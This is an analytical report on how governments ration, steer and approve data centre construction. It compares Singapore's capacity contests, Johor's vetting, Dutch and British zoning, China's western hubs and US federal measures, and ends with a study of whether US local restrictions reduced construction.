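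The contest took less than nine months, but construction takes much longer. Equinix won an award in 2023 and expects to open the resulting data centre by the end of 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). The research firm DC Byte told Lim that nobody is likely to complete a data centre on Jurong Island before 2029 or 2030, at least a decade after the halt began.

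### Why Johor grew

Johor had almost no data centres when Singapore's halt began. In 2021 it had 10 MW, in a building owned by Keppel, a company linked to the Singapore government. DC Byte counted more than 900 MW in operation by the end of 2025. Some earlier reports give 1,300 MW for 2024, which probably includes sites still under construction. The property consultancy JLL estimates that projects planned or under way would bring the total to 7,000 MW, about eight times the current level (AsiaOne, *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out*, 2026).

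The timing suggests that the halt mattered a great deal. Between 2015 and 2020, Singapore added about 160 MW a year while Johor added almost nothing. Developers evidently preferred Singapore while they could build there, even though land in Johor was much cheaper. At that rate, Singapore would have added about 800 MW between 2020 and 2025, nearly as much as Johor did. The halt could therefore account for most of Johor's present capacity, provided Singapore could have found the land and power to keep building.

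Singapore's rationing can't account for the 7,000 MW planned in Johor. At the rate Singapore's data centres used electricity per megawatt of capacity in 2020, 7,000 MW would use about half as much electricity as the whole country did that year. Singapore could not have hosted that much under any planning policy. Worldwide demand for AI, together with Johor's land and power, has to explain most of these plans.

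Lower costs helped draw data centres to Johor. Singapore was the world's second most expensive place to build a data centre in 2025, at $14.53 million per megawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). New Straits Times' *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids* (2024) puts the cost in Malaysia at about $10 million per megawatt. At those prices, a 50 MW site would cost about $227 million less to build in Johor. Electricity costs 12.76 to 17.22 Singapore cents per kilowatt-hour in Johor and 30.49 in Singapore, according to Lim. If the site used 80% of its maximum power, it would save roughly $36–48 million a year on electricity.

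Many countries have cheap land, but Johor's is within about 50 kilometres of Singapore's customers and cables. A credit analyst quoted in EdgeProp's *Johor’s proximity to Singapore remains key* says cost is not the main consideration when developers choose a location. Developers kept coming to Johor even though electricity prices for data centres there rose by 10–15% in 2025.

The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, but one operator that bought land in both Batam and Johor during the halt told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals there were quicker. In 2023 Malaysia also created a fast route for electricity connections, which cut the wait from 36–48 months to 12, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?* By the earlier American estimate, opening a 100 MW site one year sooner is worth about $543 million, or roughly six to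 seven years of Johor's savings on electricity. The halt pushed developers out of Singapore, and faster approval probably helped Johor attract them ahead of Batam.

Some of the demand for data centres in Johor had little to do with Singapore. Chinese companies began looking for sites outside China after the trade war with the United States started in 2018, and ByteDance is now the largest customer of Chinese operators in Johor. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026), which covers 2017 to 2026, attributes the growth to outside events driven by AI and to a series of small Malaysian measures adopted without a full data centre policy. This explanation fits the large projects now planned better than it fits the first few hundred megawatts of capacity.

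Singapore's rationing continues to send projects to Johor. More than 16 bidders lost in the second call. If each wanted 50 MW, together they would have more than 800 MW to build elsewhere. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

### How Johor vets applications

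Until June 2024, a developer in Johor needed only a development order from the local authority to start building. It now has to satisfy a state committee of 20 agencies first. The committee checks how much water and electricity a project would need, whether local utilities can supply them, and how efficiently the project would operate, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Developers must also show that they will create skilled, well-paid jobs and are likely to find customers.

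In its first five months the committee refused four of 14 applications from foreign operators. New Straits Times reports that most were refused because the applicants failed to show how their projects would save water and energy. Some developers had also chosen areas without adequate utilities. Singapore's second call turned away more than 80% of bidders. Johor continued to approve many projects. The Sun's *Johor approves 42 data centre projects in Q2 2025* attributes all 42 to that quarter, though the figure may be a running total.

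Johor has been stricter about water than about the number of projects. By November 2026, its 19 operating data centres had asked for 73.1 million litres of treated water a day, and the state had approved 21.3 million, or 29%. The approved amount is about 1% of the treated water Johor produces. Officials told operators who need more water for cooling to get it from Johor Special Water, a separate supply, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). A project with a reduced allocation can still proceed if its engineers find another way to cool it. The Chinese operator ZDATA says its data centre uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling circuit.

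Some of Johor's other water rules are less well designed. In November 2025 the state stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres, which officials said could use 50 million litres a day, up to 200 times as much as higher tiers, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). But the industry's tiers rate how well a site keeps running when equipment fails, not how it is cooled. The officials' figure is also more than twice the combined allocation of all 19 operating sites. Since large commercial data centres are usually Tier 3 or above, the ban probably stops few of them. A limit on litres per megawatt would be more effective.

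That same month, Johor reportedly told data centres with evaporative cooling, which loses water as vapour, that they would have to wait until 2027 for water, according to w.media's *Stressing over Johor’s ‘water stress’*. This targets water use directly, because a developer can avoid the wait by changing the cooling system.

Developers also reserved far more electricity than they used. By June 2025, operators in Johor had requested more than 1,200 MW but were drawing slightly more than 600 MW. Since early 2026, Lim reports, an operator must use at least 85% of the power it declared for its first four years or pay S$2.74 for each kilowatt of shortfall. An operator that declared 100 MW and used 50 MW would be 35 MW short and owe S$95,900. Even if charged monthly, this would total about S$1.2 million a year, very little for a site that costs about $1 billion to build. The rule would work better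 if the utility could give the unused power to someone else.

Johor's vetting can exclude a bad project, but it doesn't limit how many acceptable ones the state approves. Fifty projects might each pass a test of their own water and power use but together need more than the state can supply. Singapore avoids this by setting the total capacity before it chooses among applicants.

### What makes the scarcity credible

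A contest works only if bidders believe that losing means they cannot build. If they expect officials to release more capacity under pressure, they will lobby instead of improving their proposals. Singapore's limit is believable mainly because the government allocates both land and power through the calls, as Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green?* explains. A developer that loses therefore can't buy land elsewhere and apply to another council.

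The government awarded exactly 200 MW in 2026, although its call allowed for more if developers proposed new kinds of green energy. It had been less strict with the pilot, awarding 80 MW when analysts expected 60 MW at most.

EDB describes the contest as its "primary mechanism" for allocating capacity, but companies that promise exceptional benefits can apply separately through the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. This lets Singapore accept a valuable project that arrives between calls. It also gives large companies a reason to negotiate privately, which could weaken the contest if officials used the scheme often.

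The irregular timing of the calls is a bigger weakness. A developer that loses in 2026 doesn't know when, or whether, it can bid again. It may leave for good, or make extravagant promises in the next call because there might not be another. Officials could avoid this by publishing a timetable, even if they kept the capacity in each call small.

### Incumbents and hidden scores

All four winners in 2026 already operated data centres in Singapore, and Equinix had also won in the pilot. They may have written better bids because they had experience of cooling computers in a tropical climate, so the result doesn't prove that officials favoured them. But the procedure did give them an advantage, because developers had to register their interest by 5 December 2025, four days after the call opened, according to IMDA's *Call for Application*. A company new to the country might miss that deadline,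 which one with a Singapore office and a half-written proposal could easily meet.

Like a pause, the limit benefits existing operators, even those whose bids fail. Fitch notes that high barriers to entry and low vacancy support the value of data centres already built. A newcomer that buys a winning project also takes on the seller's commitments. Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators* advises investors to account for commitments on green energy and research when negotiating a deal.

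Outsiders can't easily check the result, because EDB said only that it would assess bids "holistically" and published no weights. Weights can decide who wins, so officials who set them after reading the bids can choose the winner. For example, if officials gave one bid 6 out of 10 for strategic value, 5 for economic value and 9 for sustainability, and gave a rival 8, 8 and 5, the rival would win by 7.0 to 6.7 with equal weights. If sustainability counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first bid would win by 7.25 to 6.5.

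Officials have some reason to keep discretion, because bidders tend to design their proposals around a published formula, and a formula may undervalue a good idea that nobody anticipated. But officials could publish the weights beforehand and the winning scores afterwards, and still reserve some of the marks for judgement. Alternatively, they could require every bidder to meet the same green and efficiency standards, then auction the capacity among those that do. Bidders would probably pay a lot for Singapore's capacity, since they compete for it even though building and power cost much less in Johor.

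Competition also encourages developers to promise more than they can deliver. Officials can meter a site's efficiency, but a promise to support research is much harder to enforce. If green fuels are still scarce in 2030, the government will have to choose between leaving finished buildings idle and relaxing the requirement that helped their owners win. EDB's announcements set no penalty for falling short. A charge for each megawatt-hour of shortfall, fixed before developers bid, would discourage them from exaggerating.

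### One planning authority or several

Singapore has no states or counties that could undercut its limit. In Malaysia, no single body decides how much the country should build. Local authorities issue development orders, Johor's committee vets projects, and a federal task force adds its own approvals. The task force has approved 27 projects worth RM226 billion since February 2025, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026).

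By 2024 the national water regulator had received 101 data centre applications from Johor and two other states, seeking 808 million litres of water a day. It had approved 45 of them, for 142 million litres a day, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. In October 2026 a federal minister warned states against promising too much water and said they sometimes approve projects without considering the available supply (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). A state that approves a project gets the investment, but the federal government has to deal with part of any resulting shortage.

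A federation could set a national total, but it would have to divide that capacity among states that each want more. If only one state set a limit, developers could apply elsewhere. Johor's stricter vetting may already be having this effect. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne republished, an analyst at the property firm Savills said investment may start flowing to other countries and enquiries about Thailand have increased.

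Rationing is more practical where one body controls something that developers can't get elsewhere. An American utility with 200 MW to spare near a major fibre hub could invite bids for it instead of serving whoever applied first. The utility would probably need a new state law to do this, because utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike and a contest requires officials to choose between them.

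## Directing projects to chosen places: the Netherlands, Britain, China and US federal land

Singapore's limits and Johor's quick approvals moved data centres across the border, although neither government had planned it. A single government can deliberately steer where data centres are built by barring them where it doesn't want them or by speeding up approval where it does.

Suppose a project would take 24 months to approve at either A, near a crowded city, or B, in a region that wants investment. If officials close A for a year, a developer can open a year sooner by choosing B, but approval there still takes 24 months. If they instead cut approval at B to 12 months, B has the same one-year advantage over A, and the data centre opens a year earlier. Speeding up B therefore looks better, but it is harder, because officials must control the slowest step, which is often the grid connection,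 while a closure needs little more than legal authority. However, closing A doesn't ensure that the developer goes to B, since it may prefer a third place, perhaps abroad.

Counting the data centres in the favoured place would overstate the effect of either method, because some developers would have chosen it anyway. The best evidence of that is usually where they were building before the policy began.

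| Country | Places restricted | Places favoured | What developers get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The Amsterdam area from 2019; nearly the whole country, for very large sites, from 2022 | Eemshaven and Middenmeer | The chance to apply |
| Britain | None | Five AI Growth Zones | Grid priority, cheaper power and planning help |
| China | Beijing, Shanghai and some other eastern cities | Eight national hubs, five of them inland | Easier energy approval, land and cheap power |
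| United States (federal) | None | Federal land, including four Energy Department sites | Leases and faster federal permits |

### Closing places: the Netherlands

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres because they were short of land and grid capacity. The halt lasted about a year, while the two councils wrote new rules. Amsterdam then confined new data centres to designated areas, required a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, and allowed up to 670 megavolt-amperes of growth by 2030. That is more than twice what Singapore has awarded in its two calls, so the halt limited the industry much less than Singapore's did. In late 2023 Amsterdam decided to admit no more data centres beyond those already agreed.

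Amsterdam's rules mostly affected operators that rent space to many customers and want to be near the city's internet exchanges, while the largest technology companies were looking for farmland. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, about 50 kilometres east of Amsterdam, approved a plan for Meta to build a 166-hectare campus that could draw about 200 MW. The plan caused a national controversy, partly because the state owned some of the land.

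On 16 February 2022 the Dutch national government barred municipalities from allowing new "hyperscale" data centres for nine months, and it later made the restriction permanent. The rule covers sites larger than 10 hectares with a grid connection of at least 70 MW. It exempts Eemshaven on the north coast and Middenmeer in the north-west, which both have strong power connections and land set aside for industry. Developers can apply to build in these areas, but the municipality can still refuse.

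The rule applies only to sites that exceed both thresholds, so a developer could put 200 MW on nine hectares almost anywhere with enough power. A single threshold in megawatts would have been harder to avoid. In 2024 Google announced a €600 million data centre on an industrial estate in the city of Groningen, outside the two exempt areas.

The large campuses are in the exempt areas, but this is weak evidence that the rule steered them there, because the government in effect drew its exemptions around existing clusters. Google opened its Eemshaven data centre in 2016, and Microsoft was already building at Middenmeer by then. Most of the later expansion in these areas would probably have happened without the rule.

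The rule's clearer effect is on places where councils would otherwise have approved data centres. Zeewolde is a poor example of this, because its council had adopted the plan for Meta's campus before the national restriction began. A party that opposed the campus won the most council seats in March 2022, and Meta gave up the project that July. It did not move the campus to Eemshaven or Middenmeer. Meta had announced a large campus at Talavera de la Reina in Spain that spring, but there is no evidence that it replaced the Zeewolde project. Residents and farmers have also successfully challenged a hyperscale site in the Dutch courts over environmental damage and its nitrogen permit, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026).

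### Speeding places up: Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain has named five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland, and promised better terms to developers who build there. It has not closed any region to data centres.

The government set out most of that deal in November 2025. It would remove speculative projects from the grid queue, reserve the capacity for the zones, and perhaps let developers build their own high-voltage equipment. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a summary by the law firm CMS, also lists £4.5 million for a national team of planners to help councils with data centre applications, and the use of existing powers to keep other development off the land. In a written answer, the minister Baroness Lloyd (2025) promised £5 million per zone for skills and the local use of AI, and said English councils would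 keep all the growth in business rates, a property tax on firms, for 25 years.

Scotland and northern England often have more wind power than the lines to the south can carry, so the grid operator pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use some of the electricity that would otherwise go ungenerated. The government therefore proposed electricity price discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500 MW site running at 80% of its maximum power would save up to £84 million a year in Scotland and £49 million in the North East.

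Opening a 500 MW site a year sooner is worth about $2.7 billion by the American estimate used earlier, or roughly 25 years of the Scottish discount. The grid priority should therefore attract developers far more than the cheaper power does. The discount is also taken off a high price. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

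To qualify as a zone, a site must show that it can get 500 MW by 2030. Osborne Clarke points out that many developers would need a zone's grid priority to meet that test, but they get that priority only after they qualify. Sites that already have a grid offer pass most easily, and they are also the most likely to go ahead without help.

The North East zone seems to fit that description. The government named it in September 2025, but ten large data centres in the region had already received planning permission in March, and nobody was planning any others. These findings come from *Zoned Out*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, as summarised in *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), whose author is a critic of the zones and advised on the report. *Zoned Out* also found that the £20 billion of investment the government advertised was officials' estimate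 of how much more investment it would take to use the site's electricity supply, and that nobody had committed the money.

The zone can't have caused developers to choose sites where they already had planning permission. It could still speed up their grid connections or persuade a tenant to sign, which matters if the sites would otherwise stay undeveloped. But a tenant may also leave. OpenAI had planned to put part of its British project at Cobalt Park, in the North East zone, but then paused the whole project. The law firm Osborne Clarke mentions uncertainty over copyright law as one factor in the pause.

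Employment figures for the zones are no more reliable. According to EuropeanPowell, the government took its forecast of 5,000 jobs in the North East from the developer, then scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. A minister put the direct jobs in the North East at 1,600, of which 1,200 were in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 for each data centre.

### What Britain had built by late 2026

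POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing by Parliament's science office, puts planned investment across the five zones at £28.2 billion and expected jobs at 15,000. Neither figure measures how many megawatts are running. The electricity discount was due to begin in April 2027 at the earliest, so no data centre could have received it by the end of 2026.

National figures suggest slow progress. The government wants 6 GW by 2030, compared with about 2 GW now. Koopman (2026), in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, cites research by Science Works showing that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction in October 2026 and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Koopman also reports that developers plan to quadruple the country's capacity by 2030, which would add about 6 GW. If the 13% refers to that increase, builders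 have started on about 780 MW, less than a fifth of the roughly 4 GW still needed to meet the government's target.

Will Stone, who contributed to the research, thinks demand for British computing may be low. A faster route can't do much about low demand. When ministers proposed that local plans should take account of the zones, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys made a related objection in *What does the new NPPF mean for data centres?* It said that different kinds of data centre need different locations, and that customers such as Google and Microsoft decide where they go.

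Developers are still choosing sites outside the zones. In July 2026 the property company Tritax Big Box secured permission for 107 MW at Slough, in the established market west of London. Its announcement, *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*, says that a tenancy agreement is already with lawyers and promises an accelerated route to power. A developer that can get power quickly near London has little reason to go to a zone. Delays in getting power may also drive developers away altogether. Koopman reports that Microsoft withdrew from an Essex project with the British company Nscale after such delays.

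### A faster route for every place

Since 8 January 2026, large data centres anywhere in England have been able to use the national route, in which a minister decides instead of the council. The minister admits a project to this route by issuing a section 35 direction, but the developer must still consult residents and prepare a full application before it can get permission to build.

Ministers have used these directions outside the zones. One in July concerned a campus in Dartford, Kent (New Barn Road, Dartford, 2026). In December they issued another for a campus near King's Lynn, less than seven weeks after the developer's request (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026). A £2 billion project at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, which could run on gas, was the first data centre to enter the route. Osborne Clarke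 was still awaiting its outcome in June.

Probably no data centre has yet received permission through Britain's national planning route. The law firm Foot Anstey says that getting a decision took an average of 3.6 years in 2024 across all kinds of infrastructure. The government said in November 2025 that it would explore cutting the decision stage from 18 months to 12.

Developers also entered the route without knowing how ministers would judge their projects. The November paper set a three-month deadline for consulting on a national policy statement, which contains the criteria. The draft appeared on 28 October 2026, more than eight months late. MPs on a special committee opened their scrutiny on 4 December and gave the public until 21 December to send evidence, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026). One of their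 questions is whether the proposed 100 MW threshold is right. The statement applies to England, although officials in Scotland and Wales may take it into account.

The national route may lead to more data centres, but it makes the zones less effective at steering where they are built. If a minister can speed up a project in Kent, Norfolk or Buckinghamshire, a developer gains less by moving to the North East. The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 also weakens the zones' appeal, because it offers quicker grid connections to "strategic" projects that pass its tests, whether or not they are in a zone. A government that wanted the zones to attract projects from elsewhere would have to offer developers something valuable that they could get only in a zone.

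### Iver and Edinburgh

Ministers damaged one project by approving it too quickly. Greystoke Land wanted to build two data centres with a combined load of 90 MW on a former landfill site near Iver, west of London. The land is in the Green Belt, where policy restricts building. Buckinghamshire Council received 63 objections, many about water and electricity, and refused permission. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then the responsible minister, overruled the council.

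Under English law, a developer must prepare a full environmental impact assessment only if officials decide that the project is likely to have significant effects on the environment. In making that decision, officials may take into account measures that would reduce the harm, but only if the developer will have to carry them out. At Iver, officials relied on such measures to conclude that no assessment was necessary, then granted permission without requiring the measures.

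The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan took the case to court in August 2025. The government at first planned to fight it, but in January 2026 it admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should cancel the permission, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Data centres: is there still a green light for new proposals?* The government had hoped to settle the measures later, when it approved the detailed design, but a recent Supreme Court judgment had ruled out that argument. The judge also allowed the groups to pursue their other complaints, including whether officials should have considered the carbon emissions from running the computers.

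Rayner could have avoided the problem by asking for a full assessment or by making the protective measures binding conditions of the permission. Either would have taken some time, though probably less than the lawsuit and a new decision. A year's delay to a 90 MW site costs its owner about $490 million, by the earlier American estimate. The developer bears most of that cost even though the minister made the error.

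Edinburgh's councillors, by contrast, refused a "green data centre" at South Gyle, in the west of the city, in February 2026, despite a recommendation to approve it. Burges Salmon reports that the project did not meet local criteria for a genuinely green scheme and that people raised concerns about its effect on the climate. Unlike Greystoke, which had a permission it couldn't rely on, a developer that receives a clear refusal at least knows what it would have to change, or can start looking elsewhere.

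Scotland has since moved further from the English approach. Developers have proposed about 24 hyperscale sites there. One, at Auchtertool in Fife, could eventually use 4,000 GWh a year, equal to 7.7% of the electricity Scotland generated in 2024. In July 2026 the national council of the Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, backed a moratorium on new hyperscale sites. The Scottish Government said it was considering a pause, among other options, according to CMS's *Scotland's data centre boom* (2026).

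The Scottish Government began by increasing scrutiny, telling councils in August to notify ministers of every new data centre application within seven days of validating it. In September it required a full environmental impact assessment for every new data centre above 50 MW, according to its *Direction for new data centres* (2026). With a fixed threshold, officials don't have to judge whether each large site needs an assessment. The same rule in England would have covered Iver and prevented the error there.

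The UK government chose the Lanarkshire zone and offers its largest electricity discount in Scotland, but the Scottish Government controls planning there. If Scottish ministers imposed a pause without exempting Lanarkshire, the UK government's grid priority would be of little use to developers, who would still need planning permission. Even debating a pause may discourage investment, because nobody knows which projects it would cover.

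### China's western hubs

China has used both methods on a much larger scale. In February 2022 its main planning agency and three other bodies approved a national scheme called East Data, West Computing, which names eight hubs. Three are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where most of the customers are. The other five are inland, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing area, where land and power are cheaper.

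China's scheme relies on an energy conservation review, which has no close equivalent in the West. Large projects must pass the review before construction starts, and local officials have their own targets for energy use. A city close to its target has a strong reason to refuse a data centre. In 2018, Beijing barred new data centres from its central districts and required a power usage effectiveness below 1.4 in the rest of the city. Shanghai set its power usage effectiveness limit at 1.3 and also limited the number of new server racks.

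Inside the hubs, the 2022 scheme set stricter limits of 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west. A site with 100 MW of computers can draw up to 125 MW in an eastern hub and 120 MW in a western one. Cool air makes the western limit easy to meet in Inner Mongolia, but it is harder to meet during Chongqing's hot summers. Officials were already worried about empty buildings, so under the scheme they also asked operators to fill at least 65% of their racks.

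Data centres did move west, but the trend began before 2022. Huawei and Tencent had already built data centres in Guizhou, and Apple had chosen a partner there to store its Chinese customers' data. The province had cheap hydropower, cool weather and an eager government. National approval probably added to the growth by making provincial officials and state-owned telephone companies confident of Beijing's support. One official target was for the hubs to provide more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. This target is a weak test of the policy, since a data centre in the hub near Shanghai counts towards it as much as one in Gansu.

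In China, customers were harder to move than data centres. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that utilisation was around 20–30% and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. These are rough estimates, and a centre may be idle because of the wrong chips or poor software rather than its location. Demand for AI has grown greatly since then, so the unused share is probably lower now.

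Location was still part of the problem. A company can easily train a model a thousand kilometres from its engineers, but many services that answer users in real time work better near those users. Chen found that demand had shifted from training towards these services. Local officials also earned credit for investment and construction, and some projects went ahead without a customer. China at least partly succeeded in directing data centres to chosen provinces, but some of the centres did little computing once built. Releasing land and power only after a developer had signed a tenant would have prevented some of the waste.

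### Federal permits and federal land in the United States

President Donald Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres and open federal land to them. It replaced a January 2025 order by President Joe Biden that had also offered federal sites. Trump's order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, and the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. Projects with at least $500 million of committed investment can also qualify.

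The order told agencies to exempt more data centre work from full environmental review. It presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger federal review. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise its rules on air, water and contaminated land, and the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for building in streams and wetlands.

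None of this changes much for a developer on ordinary private land, who seldom needs federal review and waits mainly for counties, state regulators and electric utilities. The order can still save a developer months if the site contains wetlands or protected species. The changes apply nationwide, so they don't favour any region.

The federal government can choose where data centres go on its own land. The day after the order, the Department of Energy named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have been used for nuclear work and have plenty of guarded land and existing power lines. In October 2025 the Air Force invited developers to lease land at five bases.

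A lease on federal land may free a developer from county zoning, but not from every state rule. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a mining company argued that it didn't need a state permit to mine in a national forest. The Supreme Court disagreed. It assumed for the sake of argument that federal law might displace state land-use planning there, but held that a state could still impose environmental requirements on a private company. A data centre at Savannah River would normally need a state air permit for its generators, and it would still need a source of power.

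The Energy Department originally aimed to have data centres operating on its land by the end of 2027. On that timetable, the programme would have added little or no capacity by late 2026, and it is too early to know whether it will attract projects that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The largest sites, at New Carlisle and in Wisconsin, are on private land that their developers chose without federal direction. The four nuclear sites may attract developers mainly because of their transmission lines. In that case, the government would have steered projects by owning something scarce, much as Singapore does, rather than by speeding up permitting.

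### Overriding local decisions

A government that wants data centres in particular places will eventually face a local council that disagrees. The Dutch government blocked projects that councils wanted to approve, whereas British ministers more often approve projects that councils have refused. Overriding a refusal tends to cause more trouble because the people who object have to live beside the data centre.

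English ministers can decide a data centre application in place of the local council in three ways. They can decide an appeal after the council refuses, as at Iver, call in the application before the council decides it, or admit the project to the national route, where the council never has a vote. Hutchinson (2026), in *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*, reports that ministers have taken the final decision on the Stewartby project away from Central Bedfordshire Council.

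Brick Lane, in east London, shows how much attention a small override can attract. Tower Hamlets Council rejected a £500 million redevelopment that included a data centre, and ministers then intervened (Eichler, 2026, *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan*). A public inquiry had already heard evidence for more than two weeks in October 2025. On 29 July 2026 the planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, approved the data centre. According to *Fifteen Jobs on Brick Lane*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, it will draw about 3 MW and support 15 permanent jobs, in a borough with more than 28,000 households waiting for housing. Three megawatts is less than a thousandth of the extra capacity the government wants by 2030, so if overrides use up public goodwill, this project was a poor choice for one.

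Opposition has grown along with the government's ambitions. Carbonez (2026), in *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*, describes resistance from people who live near proposed sites. In *Press the pause button on the data centre land crisis*, the countryside charity CPRE is collecting signatures for a pause until the government has a plan for where data centres should go. But the growth minister said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure", according to Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

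Part of the resentment is about who took part in the decisions. Businesses made up 79% of the organisations that met ministers about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to a Spotlight on Corruption count reported by EuropeanPowell. Two were community groups, and ministers met both only after deciding to name their areas as zones. Five of the ten councils and devolved governments affected by the zones had no contact with ministers or the most senior officials beforehand, apart from their formal applications. Earlier conversations might have identified sites with less opposition, at far less cost than a court case.

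American states can also overrule their counties and cities, which get their powers from the state. Michigan did this for wind, solar and battery projects in 2023. If a local government's rules are stricter than the state's standards, a developer of a large project can apply to the state utility commission instead. Local governments can keep control by adopting rules no stricter than the state's. When the state grants the approval, the developer must pay the host community $2,000 per megawatt. Dozens of townships and counties still sued over how the commission applied the law, and opponents tried and failed to get a repeal onto the ballot.

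The US federal government has less power to do the same. A president can speed up federal permits and lease federal land, but cannot cancel a county's zoning decision about private land. Congress could pass a law overriding local rules, as it did for interstate gas pipelines. Federal approval of a pipeline also allows the builder to take private land for it, with compensation.

Payments may soften opposition, but a government has to keep them separate from the planning decision. The British covenant calls for strategic data centres to have an agreed Local Benefit Plan, with substantial money for things like transport and parks. Under the *Wright* judgment, a donation unrelated to the use of the land can't count in favour of planning permission. The covenant seems to avoid this problem by making the plan a condition of extra government help, such as a quicker grid connection. But ministers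 may also decide the planning application for the same project, and an objector could challenge an approval in court if the decision letter treats the money as a reason for it.

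## Testing whether US local restrictions changed what was built

Overriding a local council is worthwhile only if the council's restrictions would otherwise change what developers build. American counties, cities and townships adopted hundreds of restrictions on data centres in 2026, and three groups have tried to measure their effects. One expects only three projects to be late. Another counted at least 75 projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in a single quarter. The third found a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

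### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a list of projects that includes those developers abandoned, because a list of finished buildings would omit every project that a restriction stopped. It also needs the date of each restriction, the land and permission it covers, and any exemptions. Finally, it needs similar projects in other places to estimate what would have happened without the restriction.

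The comparison matters because data centre projects often fail or run late for other reasons. Developers apply at several sites and may build at only one. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the 140 projects due that year to be late. The firm blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. So if 40% of the projects in counties with restrictions ran late, the restrictions might have had no effect.

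Displacement can also make a restriction's effect look larger than it is. Suppose developers would normally start 50 projects in counties with restrictions and 50 in counties without them. If ten projects move from the first group to the second, the counts become 40 and 60. The gap is 20 projects, although only ten moved and the national total is the same. A comparison between counties can therefore detect steering, but it can't measure how much construction has slowed nationally.

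### Miklian's comparison of 898 projects

The largest test so far is a November 2026 study by Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo. It combines data on 2,191 projects, drawn from data centre trackers, federal air-permit records and Epoch AI, with 603 restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of those restrictions in 2026.

Miklian found no record of any project in 256 of the 445 counties. Restrictions may have deterred developers from applying there, but a list of proposed projects can't show this. Another 147 counties already had a known project when they adopted their first restriction. Counties were most likely to take that step within six months of a project's announcement, so many restrictions are reactions to a particular proposal. Proposals that provoke restrictions may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they get built.

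For the main comparison, Miklian used the 898 projects with a known county and month of announcement. Of these, 110 faced an early restriction, meaning that a local government somewhere in the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 projects (16%) and 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Much of that gap reflects how recent the restricted projects are. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so they had ten months at most to break ground. Miklian therefore estimated an equation of this form:

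chance of having started = *a* + *b* × (early restriction) + *c* × log(1 + MW) + *d* × (size unknown)

The term *a* takes a different value for each month of announcement, so the equation compares projects announced in the same month. The estimate of *b*, the difference associated with an early restriction, is −7.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the original 31-point gap.

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from −16.8 to +2.0 percentage points. Across the 110 projects, the estimate amounts to about nine fewer starts than expected, though the true figure could plausibly be from 18 fewer to two more. Miklian also tried longer and shorter windows, shifted the policy dates and gave all projects equal follow-up. The estimate stayed negative each time, and the interval always included zero. The study therefore doesn't establish that early restrictions reduced construction overall,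 but it can't exclude a substantial reduction.

The equation has no good measure of how serious each project was. Projects with no reported size were about 15 percentage points less likely to have started, a bigger difference than the one for early restrictions. A developer that hasn't settled on a size is probably far from building, whatever the council does.

The order of events is another problem. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects by October 2026. The restriction came first in only eight of those cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both fell in the same month in six. A restriction can't have caused a cancellation that came before it, although the council's known intentions might have.

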